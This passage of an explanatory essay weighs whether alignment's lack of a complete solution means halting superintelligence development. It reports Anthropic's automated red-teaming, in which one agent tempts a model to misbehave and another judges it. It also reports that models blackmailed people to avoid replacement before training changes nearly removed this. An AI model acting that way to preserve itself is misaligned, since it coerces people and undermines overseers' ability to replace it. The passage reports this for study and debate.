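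### Does "unsolvable" mean "stop"?

People who agree that alignment has no complete solution draw very different conclusions. In The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence, while keeping narrow tools such as systems that predict how proteins fold. Großmann wants to spend money now on making institutions more resilient, and criticises MIRI for calling on developers to stop until someone has solved alignment, because no one may ever solve it.

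The case for banning superintelligence doesn't depend on an impossibility proof. A one-in-ten chance that superintelligence would kill everyone would be a strong reason not to build it, even if alignment were possible in principle. A proof that perfect control is impossible wouldn't justify a ban on its own, because supporters of the ban would also have to show that imperfect control is too dangerous and that governments could enforce the ban.

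Deciding whether to move safety work elsewhere requires comparing what extra effort would achieve in each place. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He estimates that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. That is a personal judgment, and 7% is still a terrible risk. But if he is even roughly right, alignment could be among the best uses of effort even without a complete solution. Yampolskiy himself said that keeping AI systems in restricted environments makes them "safer, not safe" and buys time.

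Some evidence suggests that the effort works. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Jan Leike of Anthropic wrote that alignment increasingly looks solvable. The company uses one AI agent to tempt a model into misbehaving and another model to judge the result. By this measure, its models improved a great deal during 2025. Fairly simple changes to training had almost eliminated some kinds of misbehaviour, such as blackmailing people to avoid being replaced. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, likewise describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned".

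These judgments come from inside a company that sells such models, and they predate the attack on Hugging Face. Leike also says that nobody knows how to align models whose work people can no longer understand. He hopes to build an AI that is as good as humans at alignment research and trustworthy enough to solve that problem for them. A reader commenting on the essay points out a weakness in this plan. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, but many copies of one model may all make the same one.

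Großmann's case for resilience doesn't depend on alignment being unsolvable either. Public offices rely on the time and money it takes to write hundreds of comments, applications or legal filings. AI reduces both enough for people to overwhelm these offices, even if every system involved does exactly what its user intended.
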